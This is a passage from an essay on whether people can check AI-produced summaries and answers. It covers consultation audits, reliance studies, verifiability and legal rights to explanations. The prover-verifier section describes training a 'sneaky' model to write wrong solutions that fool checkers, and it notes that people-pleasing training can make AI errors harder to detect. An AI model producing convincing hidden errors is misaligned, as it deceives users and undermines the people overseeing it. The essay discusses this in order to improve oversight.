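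The researchers compared the moderators' choices with random ones, with lists written by GPT-4o, and with lists that an optimisation program picked from the participants' own questions. Averaging their results over the 12 sessions gives:

| Who or what made the list | Average score (lower is better) | Sessions scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 12 |
| Moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, typical list | 0.82 | 3 |
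| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.44 | 0 |
| Optimisation program | 0.37 | 0 |

The worst list came from a moderator at a 2023 forum on AI chatbots. It overlooked a group of about 60 of the 293 questions, although a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a place on it.

The last two rows look best partly because the researchers selected those lists for their low scores. The useful comparison is between the moderators and a typical GPT-4o list, which did better on average but still failed in some sessions. De and colleagues note that choosing from people's own questions may help build trust, since participants can recognise their words.

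All these scores depend on the estimates of support. In a test on question pairs from the website Quora, the embeddings rated a duplicate pair as more similar than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. The researchers could not ask the original participants whether they felt represented. The method would also be riskier for statements than for questions, because opposing statements such as "keep the lane" and "scrap the lane" use nearly the same words.

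Real votes would be better, but large consultations don't collect enough of them. In Bowling Green, 7,700 people cast a million votes, or about 130 each. The average participant therefore voted on about 3% of the ideas, and an auditor would have to guess their votes on the rest.

Other researchers build the standard into the system that makes the list. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present PROSE, a program that writes a proportional set of statements, using a language model to predict who would support each one. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the standard to ranking online comments about campus protests. Doing so improved representation without making the top comments less civil or lowering their conversational quality in other ways.

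### Costs, copies and privacy

Published estimates of the savings from AI summaries are large, but they measure different things. The archived government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives an early estimate that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods of analysis, on which the government spends about £20 million a year. People still have to review themes and write the report, so the Department for Transport expects its tool to save only 50% to 70% of the whole cost of a medium-sized consultation.

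Having people check every label would take up some of the time that AI saves. Reviewers of the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds per response, so 100,000 responses would take more than 500 hours. The Department for Transport makes this check optional and prefers that people review the list of themes. A computer alone can run an audit for justified representation once the votes or estimates exist.

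Counting people instead of comments keeps one person from gaining influence by submitting the same complaint 500 times, but that person could still invent 500 people. In the bus-lane example, 25 fake residents who all backed one statement would bring the total to 125 and could claim one of the five places. Mahajan's filter for near-identical responses removed only two per topic in Canada. It compared wording, so it would miss a campaign in which an AI system worded every letter differently.

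Checking identities would help, but Bowling Green promised anonymity, and many people will say more about their employer or their benefits if nobody can trace it to them. Publishing data creates a similar conflict. Canada's dataset gives each respondent a number, which let Mahajan follow 2,392 people across both topics. But anyone can also use that number to gather everything a person wrote, and an unusual story may be enough to identify them. A council could replace the 20 names in a certificate with random codes and tell each resident their own code, but free text would still need careful editing.

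### Objecting to the summary

People objected to Canada's summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) used two AI systems to help compare the ministry's account of 32 expert reports with the reports themselves. The experts had disagreed about how quickly to regulate AI, but Geist found that the summary largely replaced this disagreement with agreement that trust matters. The news site BetaKit counted keywords in the public responses and reported in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* that 35.6% mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since someone who writes "privacy" may be praising the current rules, but they showed readers roughly how often each theme came up, which the official summary did not.

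Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that these critics could make their case only because ISED had published the data and disclosed its use of AI. They had no formal way to get a sentence in the summary changed. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the summary and the data. Some civil society groups had already boycotted the consultation over its short deadline and choice of experts and set up their own consultation, and no audit of the responses could detect that these groups were missing.

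In the Consult evaluations, reviewers judged what respondents had meant, and nobody asked the respondents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes letting participants challenge how a system represents them and request a different framing. Mahajan's open-source software can already generate a page showing each person whether the summary reflects their submission. A council could add a "This isn't what I said" button and publish how many people used it.

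Justified representation would also let people object as a group. Twenty residents who feel left out could write and sign a statement and send it to the council. The council would then have to publish it or show that one of the residents had supported a statement already on the list.

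## Whether laypeople can check and challenge a certificate

Residents need no training to say that a summary left them out. Most certificates ask more of a layperson. To correct a false claim with a certificate, someone has to:

1. notice that the claim has a certificate;
2. understand what it covers;
3. run the check, or follow someone else's;
4. find the fault;
5. get the claim changed.

Researchers rarely measure these steps separately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using fallible AI systems. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answers, but only six examined whether people verified them, and only two whether people doubted them. The available evidence suggests that most people stop at the second or third step. Many who go further miss the fault, and there is hardly any research on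 the fifth step.

### The browser padlock

For decades, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a secure website. The padlock meant that the browser had automatically used the site's digital certificate to confirm that the connection was encrypted and led to the address shown.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, asked 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser to judge an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who saw a padlock, 44% mentioned it when explaining their judgement. The share who notice it in ordinary browsing is probably lower, because the survey prompted people to think about security.

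Far fewer understood the padlock. Asked what it meant, only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else. A further 59% chose a secure connection along with guarantees the padlock doesn't provide, and 30% didn't choose a secure connection at all. A fraudulent shop can also have a secure connection. Of the people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

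Browsers had made the third step effortless, but most people still misread the padlock that showed the result. Google eventually decided to replace it with a more neutral icon. By then, TechSpot reports, more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used secure connections, so the padlock hardly distinguished one website from another.

Content credentials for photographs and videos, under a standard called C2PA, could repeat this mistake. They can record who or what made an image and whether anyone has edited it. But according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that software can detect tampering with the credentials and certain parts of the file. It doesn't guarantee that the image is authentic, although some of its promoters have overstated what it does.

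### How many people run a check

Estonians who vote online can use an app to check their vote. Nearly 10% did in the 2024 European election, a record according to RIA's *I-voting* (2025). Those voters had an official tool and a direct interest in the result, so a certificate attached to a chatbot's answer will probably be checked less often.

People do question chatbots, but mostly by asking the chatbot itself. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. When users replied to an answer that contained something checkable, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. About 32% of these answers appealed to an authority such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The records may be missing some links that users saw, and they don't show whether anyone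 clicked a link or searched elsewhere.

Whether people check an AI's answer depends on the effort and the stakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. The AI sometimes explained its answer by showing a route. The explanation did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy mazes, but it did on harder ones, because following the route took much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted less wrong advice when the explanation was easier to read or when a correct answer earned more money.

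Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit. In the simplest version, a check that always finds mistakes is worth running if

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check.

If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistake would cost £50, the check is worth up to £5 of the user's time. Someone claiming a housing grant could easily have that much at stake. A resident misled about the bus lane loses almost nothing personally, because one person's opinion rarely changes a council's decision. Most residents could therefore reasonably skip even a fairly easy check, although the mistake could do the town a lot of harm.

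General warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" don't seem to change this much. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that such warnings help. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising.

### When people accept wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI system. Some answers came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant pages, or both.

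| Material with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The rates for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

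Three of the twelve wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers with explanations. So most readers can miss a fault that takes no specialist knowledge to spot.

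In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people supporting material and asked them to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. About 70% of the answers were correct. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a second AI system's explanation. The researchers excluded people who hadn't opened enough of the material. The last two rows below follow from the averages they report.

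| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups had nearly the same overall accuracy but differed greatly in how often they caught mistakes. People who read the AI explanation accepted about three in five wrong answers, three times the rate of those who read the paragraphs. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, though they didn't trust their supporting material more than the others trusted theirs.

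The best material to show people depends on how reliable the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, those reading explanations would judge about 95% of its answers correctly. Those reading paragraphs would judge only 84% correctly, because they would reject many right answers. Explanations might then look better on average but still be a poor way to find out that a particular claim is false.

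### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They judge improvement by whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", the person must trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws a route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall.

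Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the person working alone is right with probability h. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem independently, together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h.

With a and h both at 70%, this gives 91%. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. These figures assume that the person does no worse than usual on the problems the AI gets wrong, though those may be the hardest ones.

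Most explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze. An AI might say that a film review is positive and highlight the words "wowed" and "engaging". Both words are in the review and did influence the AI, but the reader still has to read the rest to learn that the reviewer hated the film. Even in a maze, checking a route has limited use, because a broken route doesn't prove that no other route exists.

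Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experimental comparisons. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI did better together. The other 24 gave no clear evidence that explanations had this effect. In three of them people and AI did do better together, but showing only the AI's answer and confidence also achieved this. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, however, and knowing that an explanation worked makes it easier to decide that it "enables verification".

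Later studies mostly support the argument. People who could compare the AI's answer with Irons and colleagues' paragraphs caught more errors than people who saw the AI's explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is a partial exception, because explanations in its fact-checking experiment did not make people rely more on wrong answers. But participants also had evidence, which they often used to spot misleading explanations.

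Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested problems that participants could not verify. Participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of cases correctly. The figure was 60.4% both for people who also saw arguments for and against the answer and for people who also saw the AI's written reasoning. Palod and colleagues prefer the two-sided arguments because they led people to accept fewer wrong answers. However, each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so a gap of under seven points could easily be chance.

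In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's working and 80.9% with it, again too small a difference to mean much. The more useful results come from tests that replaced the students with AI models chosen to approximate their judgements. More accurate models did not write justifications that made their errors easier to find, and the usual training to please users could make wrong answers harder to detect. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts, helped the checkers, but rewriting the justification in a different style did not.

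This adds a condition to Fok and Weld's argument. The material has to be clear enough to follow, and it should also contain something the system could not have made up to suit its answer. The transport authority's bus lane timings meet that condition, but another paragraph from the assistant doesn't.

### Prover–verifier games

Researchers have also tried training models to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow. OpenAI's best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers.

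1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.
3. They retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and repeated the process.

The sneaky role forces the verifier to learn more than what a good solution usually looks like. If the game works perfectly, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and no wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. These two conditions correspond to completeness and soundness, and real models meet them only approximately.

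Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a model only to get answers right, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. But over successive rounds of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues call that test potentially flawed. If the effect is real, the same training could teach a dishonest system to write errors that people miss.

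Making solutions easier to check reduced the prover's accuracy, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correct answers solved 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

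| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used small, old models and ran no tests with people, so they don't know whether their translations help anyone. They also acknowledge that their version of the 2024 method may have done badly partly because it didn't let the models reason before writing the proof.

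The translation isn't a record of how the solver reached its answer. That need not matter much for a single decision, because a proof can be valid however someone found it. But the method needs training problems with known answers, and nobody has thousands of those about whether bus lanes work.

### Asking someone else to check

People can also delegate the check, most easily to their own AI assistant. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a weaker model checked a stronger model's answers to graduate-level science questions. The stronger model broke its argument into a few separate claims, and the weaker one challenged the most doubtful. The weaker model accepted 77% of the answers unchanged, and 84.2% of those were right. Accuracy on the rest was about 30 points lower. At these rates, the checker would approve about 65 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of 100.

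On a much harder test, with some weaker pairs of models, approved answers were no more likely to be right than rejected ones, or were less likely. A layperson would not easily notice, because the assistant can still approve and reject answers as usual. A resident's assistant might also share the council assistant's errors if both come from the same company or read the same planted web page.

Human delegates have other strengths and weaknesses. Journalists can make a fault public, as BetaKit did with Canada's consultation, but they choose stories that interest their readers. Auditors can see confidential records, though the organisation they audit often pays them. Opposing parties have the best motive to look for faults, and in the New York case with invented citations, the other side's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. But opponents have no reason to point out evidence that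 helps the claim.

Supporters of public certificates can reasonably argue that a few good checkers are enough. In Estonia, if somebody altered 100 online votes at random and one voter in ten used the app to check their vote, the chance that none of those 100 voters checked would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The checks would therefore also help protect the 90% of voters who didn't use the app. Officials also count the online votes in public, with observers present, according to Valimised.ee. A voter who finds a problem during the voting period can correct it by voting again.

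The checkers have to be independent for this to work. If ten checkers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten use the same program and so miss the same faults, the chance stays near 20%. Someone could also avoid detection by altering the votes of people who seem unlikely to check. The checkers need the files, enough computing power and permission to publish what they find.

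The main objection is that this brings back deference to experts. Jülich wants certificates so that citizens can examine one another's reasons, but a resident who accepts a Lean proof because five professors approved the statement is trusting the professors. A certificate improves on an ordinary expert opinion because a rival expert can examine the same object and point to a specific fault, so the public doesn't have to rely on one person's honesty. But if two statisticians disagree about whether a calibration set is representative, most residents will again have to judge by reputation.

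As with Jülich's rule, delegation works better for running a check than for choosing the specification. The specification should stay open to the people it affects, and they would need it in ordinary words, which the padlock never provided.

### Legal rights to reasons and review

Someone who finds a fault still needs a person or organisation that has to respond. The law already requires such a response for some decisions about individuals.

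In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or say how to obtain them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or a failing score. Lenders often choose from standard reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The regulation's official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, and lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

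These duties remain in force and cover decisions made by algorithms, but they don't entitle the applicant to a new decision. If the problem is an error in a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant dispute the entry, and the reporting agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Together, the two laws let some people learn the reason for a decision and get the error behind it corrected, provided the fault is in the data and not in the lender's rule.

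The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

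In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the organisation actually used their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. A formal proof alone would probably not count as an explanation under this ruling, though it could be useful to the regulator.

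The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision, but not a right to a new decision. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. If the rules that define those systems are delayed, the right to an explanation will apply to few decisions in the meantime.

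### What the person would need to receive

Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. A proof that the refusal follows from the lender's rule would mean little to most applicants. The following would be more useful:

- **The facts used:** "We recorded a monthly income of $2,900, from your bank statements for March to May."
- **The rule applied:** "This loan requires $3,200 a month", with the date and version of the rule.
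- **What would change the result:** "With a recorded income of $3,200, you would have met this requirement."
- **What the check leaves out:** "We have not checked whether you have income from other accounts."
- **Where to object:** the name of someone who can change the decision, the deadline, and what happens to the loan offer in the meantime.
- **The technical file:** the proof, the source records and the checker's version, in a form that the applicant can pass to an adviser or regulator.

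An applicant who has a second job can find the fault in the first line without knowing any logic. An adviser can use the technical file to check whether the lender applied the stated rule. Someone who thinks the $3,200 limit is unfair has a harder task, because the rights to reasons and review apply to individual decisions and seldom require a lender to reconsider its general rule.

Most public claims are not decisions about anyone in particular, so these rights don't apply. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot after a passenger relied on it and lost money. By contrast, a resident who reads a wrong figure about the bus lane has usually suffered no loss that a tribunal could compensate. The publisher of such a claim would have to provide its own way to challenge it, by naming an editor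 or official who must answer objections by a set date and by attaching any correction to the original claim.
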